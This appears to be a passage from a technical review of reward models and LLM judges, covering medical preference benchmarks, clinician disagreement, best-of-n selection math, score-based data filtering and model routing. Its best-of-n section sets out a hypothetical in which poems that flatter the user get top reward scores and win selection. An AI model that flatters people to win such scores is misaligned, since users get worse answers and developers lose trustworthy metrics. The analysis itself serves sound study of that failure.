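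*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,026 questions about medical images, covering 13 organs or body regions and 8 clinical departments. The researchers kept questions that at most two of five small models could answer, and medical professionals then checked them. For each question, the researchers sampled two answers from a pool generated by 12 models. Three general practitioners with four to five years of experience judged which answer was better on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality.

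The 32 existing models that the benchmark compares are all LLM judges that accept images. None is a scalar reward model, despite the benchmark's name. OpenAI's o1 agreed with the doctors most often, at 68.9%, followed by Qwen2-VL-72B at 65.3%. Five models built for medicine scored between 51.3% and 57.8%. Size does not fully explain their lower scores, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, reached 65.0%. But the medical models date from 2023 and 2024, so they may have started from weaker general models. Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-7B on the responses a related 72-billion-parameter model gave to 10,000 other questions, which raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 57.5%.

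It is hard to tell how close 68.9% is to the best possible score. As a reliability check, the researchers report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer in a sample of 84 uncertain cases, but this always happens when three people choose between two answers. The results for single organs are also very uncertain. Accuracies for the heart and lung are nearly all multiples of 2%, which fits about 50 cases each instead of the 80 listed. With 50 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

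Text-only tests of scalar reward models in medicine are rare. *UltraMedical* (2024) describes an early test that compared medical reward models with general ones such as Starling-RM and Eurus-RM. Newer work mostly tests LLM judges, using scores for single answers instead of pairs. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues collected 9,217 physician scores from seven studies and gave the published scoring rubrics to eight language models. The table shows how often physicians agreed with each other on five tasks, and how often the closest of three leading commercial models agreed with them.

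| Task | Agreement between physicians | Closest commercial judge |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% | GPT-5, 87% |
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | Claude Opus 4.6, 82% |
| Emergency department cases from a Boston hospital | 88% | Claude Opus 4.6, 91% |
| Landmark Diagnostic Cases, on a 19-point rubric | 67% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68% |
| Grey Matters cases on patient management | 95% | Claude Opus 4.6, 84% |

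These results look good partly because the last column shows the best judge for each task, chosen after the fact. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest on three tasks but agreed with physicians on only 28% of the Landmark responses. A hospital that chose one judge in advance could do much worse than the table shows.

Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on physicians' own scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task and called the result PrecepTron. The training raised agreement from 82% to 92% on the journal's diagnostic cases and from 46% to 61% on the Landmark cases. Putting examples in the prompt didn't consistently help. So q can be quite high in medicine, at least for a model that has learned how a particular group of physicians scores a particular task.

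### How far clinicians agree

Disagreement limits accuracy in medicine too. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, includes 60,896 judgments by physicians on whether a response meets a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, and two people who each said yes at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

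Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of the disagreement, since the physician's identity accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Missing information or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although these problems explain only about 3% of it. Borgohain and Mariathas describe 81.8% of the variation in labels as a case-specific residual and compare it to noise. That comparison overstates the problem, because the residual includes real differences between good and bad responses.

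*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports a similar limit for complex clinical reasoning, where models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. Agreement alone can't establish that such a model judges as well as a physician.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, use the 5,105 HealthBench examples that concern factual accuracy to show that agreement between a model and clinicians doesn't establish how accurate either is. Two clinicians and GPT-4.1 judged each example, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. All three gave the same verdict on 3,380 examples, or 66.2%. Suppose all of those verdicts are correct. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on every other example, its accuracy was 66.2% and the clinicians' was about 88%. If it was right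 on every other example, its accuracy was 100% and the clinicians' was 78.5%. Both extremes are implausible, but the agreement data are consistent with either.

The same uncertainty arises when a judge consistently scores higher or lower than clinicians. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), an LLM judge scored AI systems that talk to patients. Its clinical safety scores averaged 0.95 points lower than the clinicians' scores, though 79% were within one point of them. The researchers consider a strict judge desirable, but the comparison can't show whether the judge is catching dangers that clinicians miss or penalising harmless answers.

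Buckley and colleagues found a reason to doubt the physicians' scores too. They gave GPT-5 only the start of each case and had PrecepTron score its answers as physicians would. On four of five management questions, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points after seeing 50 tokens or fewer (about 40 words). The questions themselves may have contained the key details, but the researchers also suggest that the rubrics give credit for good guesses. If so, a judge that accurately predicts physicians' scores would also give credit for them.

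Clinicians may also apply a different standard when they grade than when they treat patients. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the clinical criteria in a version of HealthBench for professionals to passages in guidelines or similar documents. In large studies of real care, doctors followed guidelines only an estimated 55% to 60% of the time. Some departures are mistakes, but others are good medicine. In one published case, an 87-year-old woman had swelling caused by the drug diltiazem. An AI tool that relies on guidelines recommended more of the diuretic she was taking for the swelling. Her physician instead stopped the diltiazem and reduced the diuretic, and the treatment worked.

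Kaul and Khurshid would test medical answers against what happened to real patients. They accept that people should judge qualities such as empathy. For treatment, though, a clinician never sees how the same patient would have fared if treated differently, so even an experienced clinician's preference is indirect evidence of which treatment is better.

### Choices and safety ratings in MOOVE

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, compared clinicians' preferences with the same clinicians' safety ratings. They used data from MOOVE, an online platform where more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers without knowing which models wrote them. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, with −1 or −2 indicating a clinically meaningful failure.

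For 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the researchers calculated two rates:

- The **safety contradiction rate** is the share of comparisons in which the clinician rated the chosen answer strictly lower than the rejected one.
- The **safety non-informativeness rate** is the share in which the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher than the rejected one. It includes the contradictions and all the ties.

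The share of ties is the non-informativeness rate minus the contradiction rate. The last column excludes ties and shows how often clinicians chose the answer they had rated higher.

| Criterion | Contradiction rate | Non-informativeness rate | Ties | Choice matches ratings when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 97% |
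| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 96% |

The last column shows that when clinicians considered one answer less harmful, they almost always chose it. This is evidence against Elhassan and colleagues' conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for safety. However, the figures may overstate how closely preference tracks safety, because the same person made the choice and gave the ratings, and someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything.

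When two answers seemed equally safe, clinicians had to choose on some other basis, so the ties do not show that they ignored safety. Ties seem to be common in medicine. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts saw no significant difference in correctness in up to 50% of the pairs they labelled for a medical reward model.

Comparing two equally harmful answers can hide the harm. If a clinician rates both −2 for harmlessness and picks the clearer one, the comparison records only which answer was preferred. Bradley–Terry scores are relative, so they can rank the answers but can't establish whether either is safe enough to use.

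### Surface features and the reasons clinicians give

Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predict the choice. They fitted one logistic regression on the safety ratings (accuracy and harmlessness) and another on "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness). McFadden's pseudo-R², the proportion by which a model reduces the log loss of guessing, was 0.551 for the safety ratings and 0.588 for the surface features. They express these as shares of 48.3% and 51.6%, with the remainder going to refusals and advice to seek further care.

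The surface features predict clinicians' choices only slightly better than the other group of features. Guessing has a log loss of 0.693 per comparison. The other group, with a pseudo-R² of 0.551, reduces this to 0.311, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.311) = 73% for the answer the clinician chose. The surface features give 75%, and all the features together, with a pseudo-R² of 0.731, give 83%. The two groups overlap heavily; if they contained separate information, their combined pseudo-R² would be higher.

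"Surface" is also a misleading name for the second group, because clinicians rated the clarity and completeness themselves, and an answer that omits a contraindication is both incomplete and less safe. The result therefore does not show that clinicians chose attractive formatting over safe advice. Refusals and advice to seek further care explained almost none of the clinicians' choices, but they were too rare to explain many.

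In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked their own questions and compared two models' answers. Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of these preferences. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may mention accuracy less often because both answers are usually accurate.

Clinicians tended to prefer answers with more bold text and fewer lists, while length had no clear effect after the researchers accounted for other features. Adjusting for style barely changed the models' ratings, and the adjusted and original ratings had a correlation of 0.96. This suggests that style does not determine which models rank highest, although it may still decide individual comparisons. Wu and colleagues did not collect separate safety ratings, and they acknowledge that clinicians could prefer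 persuasive but incorrect answers.

### The most preferred model and its failures

MOOVE's comparison of whole models will probably be its most quoted. The table gives the Bradley–Terry score and the percentage of −1 or −2 ratings for 7 of the 12 models with published results.

| Model | Place by preference | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
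| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11 | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS-120B most, but it had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 6.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, the second least preferred model. However, the second and third most preferred models also had low failure rates, and the least preferred had a high one.

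The failure rates are not directly comparable, because the models answered different cases. Across all models, 1.4% of ratings in reproductive health were harmlessness failures, compared with 31.2% in pathology. A model with these rates would have an overall rate of about 7% if 18% of its cases came from pathology and the rest from reproductive health, and about 18% if 56% came from pathology. Differences in cases alone could therefore explain the whole difference in failure rates. They should affect the preference scores less, because each comparison is between answers to the same case.

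Image tasks add to the problem. Only some of the models had to interpret electrocardiograms, and clinicians found accuracy failures in 86.9% of answers about them. The five models with published results on these images had overall accuracy failure rates between 26.3% and 42.0%, while no other model exceeded 18.4%. Llama-3.3-70B's failure rate of 0.0% probably rests on very few ratings, since the 95% confidence interval for its average accuracy runs from 1.01 to 2.32 on a scale that ends at 2.

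Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. This means that preferred models fail more often if they coded preference as a rank, with 1 for the favourite, but less often if they used the Bradley–Terry score. However, the published results for the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.06 between that score and failures. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5, so the data do not show whether preferred models are safer or more dangerous.

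The paper has other inconsistencies. The text refers to 13 models and says some of the most preferred have negative average ratings, but the only negative average in the table belongs to the ninth-placed model. The paper also reports harmlessness failure rates of 22.0% for short cases and 36.9% for long ones, although no individual model exceeds 18.0%. The researchers may have calculated these rates differently, but the paper does not explain how.

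The individual comparisons are stronger evidence than the model ranking, because the same clinician judged both answers to the same case. They suggest that clinicians usually prefer the answer they think is safer, but that their preference can fail to reveal a danger present in both.

### Letting safety ratings override the choice

To make the ranking safer, Elhassan and colleagues recorded answer B as the winner if a clinician preferred answer A but rated B higher on harmlessness or accuracy. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model again, and report that the change moved several models up or down the ranking.

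The rule assumes that the ratings are more trustworthy than the clinician's choice, and that any difference between ratings outweighs everything else. Suppose a clinician rates answer A +1 and answer B +2 for harmlessness but prefers A because it answers the question more fully. The rule makes B the winner, although both answers have acceptable ratings. It also lets accuracy ratings override choices, even though clinicians agreed less on accuracy than on harmlessness.

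When the criteria conflict, the rule gives the win to the answer the clinician rejected. Suppose answer A is more accurate and answer B is less harmful. If the clinician chooses A, that contradicts the harmlessness ratings, so the rule switches the win to B. Likewise, choosing B contradicts the accuracy ratings and switches the win to A. To work, the rule would need to specify which criterion takes priority.

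Given the contradiction rates in the 5,168 comparisons, the rule would change 4.0% to 6.1% of choices. It does not change ties, including those between two dangerous answers, or correct for differences in the cases each model received. Reporting the rate of serious failures separately, as Elhassan and colleagues also recommend, gives a clearer warning.

### From clinicians' choices to a reward model

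Nobody trained a reward model on the MOOVE choices in this study, so how they would affect its scores is an inference. A model trained on them would probably learn to score safer answers higher, because clinicians usually chose the answer rated safer when the ratings differed. It would also learn the qualities that decided between answers with equal safety ratings, such as clarity and completeness. If the clearer of two new answers were more dangerous, their scores would depend on how strongly the model had learned each preference and whether it could detect the danger.

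*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training can confuse style with correctness. In direct preference optimisation for medical models that process images, developers often use a short, structured reference answer as the preferred response and a longer answer from the model as the rejected one. The important difference may be a single detail, such as which side of the body is affected, but the answers also differ in length and format. In the paper's experiment, the model ranked the training pairs correctly and copied the references' length without becoming more medically accurate. These labels came from reference answers, so the result doesn't show that clinicians' choices would have the same effect.

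Xu and colleagues, who also turn clinical guidelines into rubrics for training, try to use pairs of equally correct answers instead of discarding them. For each pair, they add the term −log σ(|r(x, A) − r(x, B)|) to the training loss, and they report that this improves accuracy by 1% to 2%. But the term as printed gets smaller as the gap between the two scores grows, so it would push the scores apart, which is the opposite of what they intend. The paper may be missing a minus sign before the absolute value, which would bring the scores together.

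Clinicians' everyday decisions could provide far more data than paid comparisons, but those decisions depend on more than the quality of the advice. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, imagine an AI system that correctly recommends a heart failure drug to 50 primary care clinicians. Thirty-five reject it because they are not confident about starting the drug themselves. A reward model trained on these decisions would score the recommendation poorly, and the system would stop making it, an effect the researchers call **suppression bias**. Payment can also distort the data, for instance when a clinic earns more by referring the patient to a specialist.

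Singh and colleagues propose training a second model to estimate each clinician's skill with a given treatment, so that the reward model gives less weight to decisions that reflect inexperience. The system would also record how patients fared. They developed the idea while working with a clinical AI system already in use, but have not yet published a test of it.

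## What happens when the score picks the answer, the training data or the model?

Best-of-n sampling, data filtering and routing use a reward model's score to choose answers, training data and models, respectively, without training a language model to raise that score. Errors in the score do harm by leading the developer to keep worse options and discard better ones.

### What best-of-n gains

The gain from best-of-n depends on how closely the score tracks quality among the n responses from which the developer picks the highest-scoring one.

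*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives the gain for an idealised case. The paper is about choosing among machine-learning programs before running them, but the derivation applies equally to poems or legal drafts.

Let V be a response's quality and S its score, both measured in standard deviations from the average response to the prompt. Assume V and S are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and draw two responses at random. The difference in quality, U = V₁ − V₂, and the difference in score, W = S₁ − S₂, also have correlation ρ, because taking differences doubles both variances and the covariance. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when U and W have the same sign.

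To find how often this happens, write U = √2 X and W = √2 (ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Y), where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. On a plane, the point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The signs of U and W differ only in two opposite wedges between the lines U = 0 and W = 0, each with an angle of arccos ρ. These wedges cover a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions, so

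pairwise accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The gain from best-of-n follows in one more step. A response with score S has an expected quality of ρS, and the highest of n scores is on average e(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The expected quality of the chosen response is therefore

gain = ρ × e(n).

For n = 16, e(n) is 1.77. A reward model with 78% pairwise accuracy has ρ = sin(0.28π) = 0.77, so choosing the response it scores highest out of 16 raises expected quality by 0.77 × 1.77 = 1.36 standard deviations. The table applies the formula to several accuracies.

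| Pairwise accuracy | Where this accuracy occurs | ρ | Gain, n = 4 | Gain, n = 16 | Gain, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.9% | Claude Opus 4.7 on Chinese legal pairs | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.62 | 2.15 |
| 78% | Best trained models on Reddit stories | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| 62.6% | RM-Mistral-7B on English creative writing | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 52.7% | Average scalar model on WritingPreferenceBench | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
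| 40% | Hypothetical | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.55 | −0.72 |

A response 1.36 standard deviations above the average is better than about 91% of the candidates. A response 0.15 above it is better than about 56%, so generating 15 extra poems improves the result only slightly.

When accuracy is below 50%, best-of-n makes responses worse, and increasingly so as n grows. Lee and colleagues assume that ρ is not negative, but their derivation also holds when it is. Skywork-8B's accuracy was only 34% on Style Mimic, although each pair there compared a student's paragraph with a famous author's, rather than two random draws from one source.

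Generating more candidates is a poor substitute for a better reward model, because e(n) never exceeds √(2 ln n), which grows slowly as n increases. A reward model with 61.5% accuracy needs 907 candidates to match the gain that one with 79.4% accuracy gets from 8. The same bound implies that a reward model with 52.7% accuracy would need more than 500,000 candidates to match the gain that one with 78% accuracy gets from two.

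If a judge compares two responses at a time, a developer may run a knockout tournament instead of ranking scores. With 16 candidates, the best one must win four matches. If it wins each with probability 0.78, its chance of winning the tournament is 0.78⁴ ≈ 37%, compared with 6% for a random pick. The real probability may be higher, since the best candidate should be easier to recognise than the better response in an average pair.

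### Why published accuracy can mislead

The formula requires the accuracy on random pairs of responses to the same prompt, but benchmarks use selected pairs, often with a minimum difference in quality or, as in LitBench, in votes.

Suppose ρ = 0.5, so accuracy on random pairs is 67%. When two responses differ in quality by u standard deviations, the reward model ranks them correctly with probability

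Φ(ρu / √(2(1 − ρ²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For u = 2, this is 79%. A developer who tested only such pairs and put 79% into the formula would expect a gain of about 1.4 from 16 candidates. The true gain would be 0.88.

Noisy labels instead make a model look less accurate than it is. If a model ranks 78% of pairs correctly but 20% of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is 0.78 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.2 = 67%. A developer relying on that figure would expect too little from best-of-n. We can't tell which error is larger without knowing how the researchers selected and labelled the pairs.

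The size of a standard deviation matters too. If a language model writes 16 nearly identical poems, even a perfect reward model can't pick one that is much better than the rest. LitBench's human study may be an example. If the reward model is 78% accurate, the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories should differ by 2 × 0.77 × 2.34 = 3.6 standard deviations of quality. Yet crowd workers preferred the highest-scoring story only 57% of the time.

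Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure how bad each mistake is. Lee and colleagues give an example with two candidates. One always has a value of 0.60, and the other has a value of 0.61 with probability 51% and 0 otherwise. The second wins 51% of comparisons, but its expected value is 0.31. A medical answer that is slightly more helpful half the time and dangerous the other half poses the same problem. More generally, a low rate of pairwise errors does not guarantee a small loss in expected quality (*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, 2026).

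### Rare faults with very high scores

Best-of-n selects the response with the highest score, so it also favours the responses that the reward model overrates most. Suppose 1% of the harbour poems open by flattering the user, and the reward model scores these above all others, although their true quality is 2 standard deviations below average. On the other poems, the reward model is 78% accurate.

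If 1% of poems are flattering and the reward model scores them above all others, only about 2% of random pairs contain one, so the error lowers pairwise accuracy by less than two points. But best-of-n selects a flattering poem whenever there is at least one among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance of selecting a flattering poem | Gain without the fault | Gain with the fault |
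|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.36 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.81 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.18 | −1.68 |

With 64 candidates, the fault cancels the whole gain. With 256, the developer would do much better to return a random poem.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a formula that covers such cases without assuming normal distributions. Let u be a response's score percentile among all responses to the prompt, from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average quality of responses at that percentile. The expected quality of the chosen response is

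V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

In best-of-n, a single candidate is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the score distribution. With 64 candidates, the highest-scoring one has a 47% chance of being in the top 1%. The choice depends only on how the scores rank the candidates, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. Increasing n can lower average quality only if quality falls somewhere as the score rises.

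Whether quality falls at the top depends on the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues analyse scores that equal true quality plus a random error, where quality has an upper limit:

- **Normal errors.** Very large errors are so rare that an extreme score is good evidence of high quality. More candidates keep helping.
- **Laplace errors.** Large errors are more common, and the gain levels off.
- **Heavy-tailed errors.** Huge errors are common enough to explain almost any extreme score. The chosen response's expected quality eventually returns to the average.
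- **Errors that vary most for bad responses.** The highest scores come mainly from bad responses that the model happens to overrate. Best-of-n can then do worse than a random choice, even if each error is normally distributed.

Their simulations, which use up to 512 candidates, match this analysis. In one simulated case where quality eventually fell as n grew, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Mildly heavy tails caused no decline within 512 candidates, so a test with a few hundred responses cannot rule out a decline at larger n.

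Real reward models did better than these cases might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined public data with 32 responses per prompt from four language models, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. Clear failures were rare, and all involved code generation. They also had four reward models score 256 answers to each problem in a mathematics set. With the question visible, none showed a statistically clear decline in the share of correct choices as the number of candidates grew. When the researchers hid the question from a Tulu reward model, that share peaked at 4 candidates on one test and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256.

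These tasks all have answers that a program can check, so the results don't show how often best-of-n fails for poems or legal memos. Quality also may not be normally distributed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots 8,192 "gold" scores, which stand in for true quality, for each of four prompts, and the scores depart from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails. The formula ρ × e(n) is therefore best for rough comparisons at small n.

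### One cut-off for every genre

Developers building a training set often have more responses than they need and keep those with high scores. If they apply one cut-off to every prompt, the offset c(x) affects which responses they keep.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 emails, 1,000 short stories and 1,000 poems. Each genre has the same mix of good and bad examples, but the reward model's offsets give the genres different average scores. Within each genre, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The developer keeps everything that scores above 5.

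| Genre | Average score | Kept with a cut-off of 5 | Share of the filtered data | Kept if the developer takes the top 39.1% of each genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 6.0 | 841 | 72% | 391 |
| Short stories | 4.5 | 309 | 26% | 391 |
| Poems | 3.0 | 23 | 2% | 391 |

The filter removes nearly all the poems, although by assumption they are as good as the emails. It keeps emails that score almost one standard deviation below the average email but rejects poems that score 1.9 standard deviations above the average poem.

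Adding 3 to every poem's score would increase the number of poems kept from 23 to 841 without changing pairwise accuracy. A developer therefore could not detect the missing poems from a benchmark that reports only accuracy.

A router that sends a cheap model's low-scoring answers to a more expensive model has the same weakness. With a cut-off score of 5, it would accept 84% of the cheap model's emails but only 2% of its poems.

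Taking a fixed share of each genre helps, but offsets can also differ between prompts of the same genre. A safer method is to generate several responses to each prompt and compare only those. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), a published method that Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, developed for creative tasks, works this way. It selects pairs for preference training as follows:

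1. A language model writes a pool of responses to the prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The method finds the range between the lowest and highest scores in the pool.
3. Responses near the top of that range become candidates for the "chosen" side of a pair, and responses near the bottom become candidates for the "rejected" side.
4. The method selects the most unusual of the high-scoring responses and the most typical of the low-scoring ones.

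Suppose the scores for one prompt run from 2 to 10 and the developer accepts the top and bottom quarters of the range. The cut-offs are then 8 and 4. If the offset for that prompt were 5 points higher, the scores would run from 7 to 15 and the cut-offs would be 13 and 9, so the method would select the same responses.

A cut-off relative to the prompt still doesn't catch faults that the reward model fails to penalise. In one of DivPO's tests, a language model had to give exactly five keywords for a story with a particular title. ArmoRM, the reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used, did not penalise answers that broke the five-word limit, so the researchers set the scores of those answers to 0 by hand during evaluation. They could do this because a program can count words, but nobody can write such a simple rule for detecting a stale metaphor.

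A drawback of relative selection is that it always picks a "best" response, even if the whole pool is bad. To avoid this, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) proposes an extra label that lets annotators reject all the responses to a prompt. The reward model learns how each response compares with that option, and a score of 0 marks the threshold for an acceptable response to that prompt. This gives the scores a common reference point that ordinary preference pairs lack, though annotators may still set a stricter standard for some genres than others.

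The table of genres is hypothetical, and its effect depends on how much real average scores vary. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, where they tried to forecast the average score of a language model's responses from the prompt alone. With the OpenAssistant reward model, their forecasts explained more of the variation over all prompts than within any one category, so average scores must differ between categories such as coding and general chat. Some of this difference may come from quality, because language models answer some kinds of prompt better than others, but the scores alone cannot show how much comes from offsets instead.

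### Sending each request to the model with the highest forecast

Hasanaliyev and colleagues made these forecasts to decide which language model should answer a request. Their method, Expected Reward Prediction, needs no responses to a new prompt. They built and tested it with five models from the Llama and Gemma families and 4,000 prompts, in four steps:

1. Each language model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The average of the 32 scores became the target.
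2. A separate embedding model turned each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content.
3. For each language model, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the average score from those numbers, using half of the prompts.
4. For a new prompt, the router calculates the five forecasts, subtracts a penalty for each model's cost and picks the highest result.

Suppose the forecasts are 7.5 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 7.0 for one with 8 billion, and the penalty is 0.01 per billion parameters. The adjusted values are 7.5 − 0.70 = 6.80 and 7.0 − 0.08 = 6.92, so the smaller model answers.

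The offset c(x) is the same for every language model that answers a given prompt, so it should largely cancel when the router compares forecasts. But it still affects the measure of forecast quality, R², which is the share of variation in average scores that the formula explains. A formula could have a high R² partly because it predicts the offset, which doesn't help the router choose a model. The table shows the range of R² over the five language models on prompts that the researchers did not use for fitting.

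| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant-RM | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B-RM | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM-RM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

A negative value means the formula does worse than always guessing the category's average. The forecasts are moderately good for coding and chat but often poor for mathematics and instruction following. None of the four categories is creative writing.

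The researchers judged the router by its regret, which is how far the chosen model's average score falls below that of the best model for the same prompt. For all three reward models, the router gave better trade-offs between cost and regret than a fixed model or a random choice. With two of the reward models, it also beat a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. Zooter, an earlier router that Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained on reward scores in *Routing to the Expert*, did about as well. Expected Reward Prediction is easier to extend, because a developer who adds a language model has to fit only one new formula.

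These averages can hide risk. A model that usually writes poor responses but occasionally writes an exceptional one can have the highest expected score, even though a user who receives a single response will probably get a poor one.

In a separate test, Hasanaliyev and colleagues replaced the reward model with a check of whether a multiple-choice answer was correct. The router again did well, on about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. This is good evidence that a simple formula can predict which language model will answer correctly. It does not show that reward scores are a good target, because the router in this test learned from the correct answers.

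### How a router can fail on poems

Suppose a company has two language models, A and B, and three kinds of request. Model A writes in a conventional style. The reward model's score equals true quality plus a bonus of 1.5 for that style. Assume the router forecasts every average score perfectly.

| Request | Share of requests | True quality of A | True quality of B | Score of A | Score of B | Router's choice |
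|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 60% | 7 | 6 | 8.5 | 6 | A |
| Code | 30% | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 8 | B |
| Poems | 10% | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7 | A |

The bonus changes the router's choice only for poems, because B's advantage there is smaller than 1.5. Every request for a poem now goes to A, which writes worse poems than B. The next table compares this router with three alternatives.

| Policy | Average score | Average true quality |
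|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 7.80 | 6.30 |
| Always use B | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| Send each request to the higher-scoring model | 8.25 | 7.20 |
| The same router, but with poems sent to B | 8.20 | 7.30 |

According to the scores, the router is perfect, with zero regret on every request. It really is better than using either model alone, so the company has good reason to keep it. But if an engineer noticed the problem and sent the poems to B, the average score would fall from 8.25 to 8.20, and the repair would look like a mistake by the company's own metric.

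The first two rows show a similar error in choosing a single model. A's average score is 1.1 points higher than B's, but its true quality is 0.4 points lower. A leaderboard that ranks language models by average reward score would put A and B in the wrong order.

### Evaluating with the same reward model

The evaluation doesn't reveal the error because the same 1.5-point bonus that leads the router to pick A for poems also raises the scores of A's poems in the test. A larger test set or new prompts would not help, since the reward model would make the same error on them. Better score predictions could even lead to worse choices, because a less accurate router would sometimes send a poem to B by accident.

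Best-of-n has a simpler version of this problem. The chosen response scores, on average, e(n) standard deviations above a random response, whatever the value of ρ. If the developer measured the gain with the score itself, every row of the best-of-n table would therefore show 1.77 for 16 candidates, and a reward model with 40% accuracy would look as successful as one with 86.9%.

Measuring by rank is no better, because the highest-scoring of n responses lies, on average, at percentile 100n/(n + 1) of the score distribution even if the scores are random numbers. For n = 16, this is the 94th percentile.

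Several published methods use the same reward model for selection and evaluation. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) used a reward model's scores to train a router that chooses between two Gemma models of different sizes, then evaluated the router with the same reward model. All the results in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) come from simulations over precomputed scores. Using one reward model for both purposes is reasonable when the question is how to find a high-scoring response with less computation, and the results are misleading only if someone takes a high score to mean high quality.

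*BEST-Route* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system in which many steps can depend on one reward model. The system combines routing with best-of-n to save money. For each request, a router estimates the probability that the best of several answers from a cheap model will score at least as high as one answer from GPT-4o. It chooses the cheapest option whose probability exceeds a threshold, or GPT-4o if none does. If it chooses a cheap model, a small reward model then picks among that model's answers.

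ArmoRM scores are the training labels for both the router and the small reward model, and the average ArmoRM score is the main measure of quality. The system cut costs by 40% with a 0.47% drop in that average, and by 60% with a 0.8% drop.

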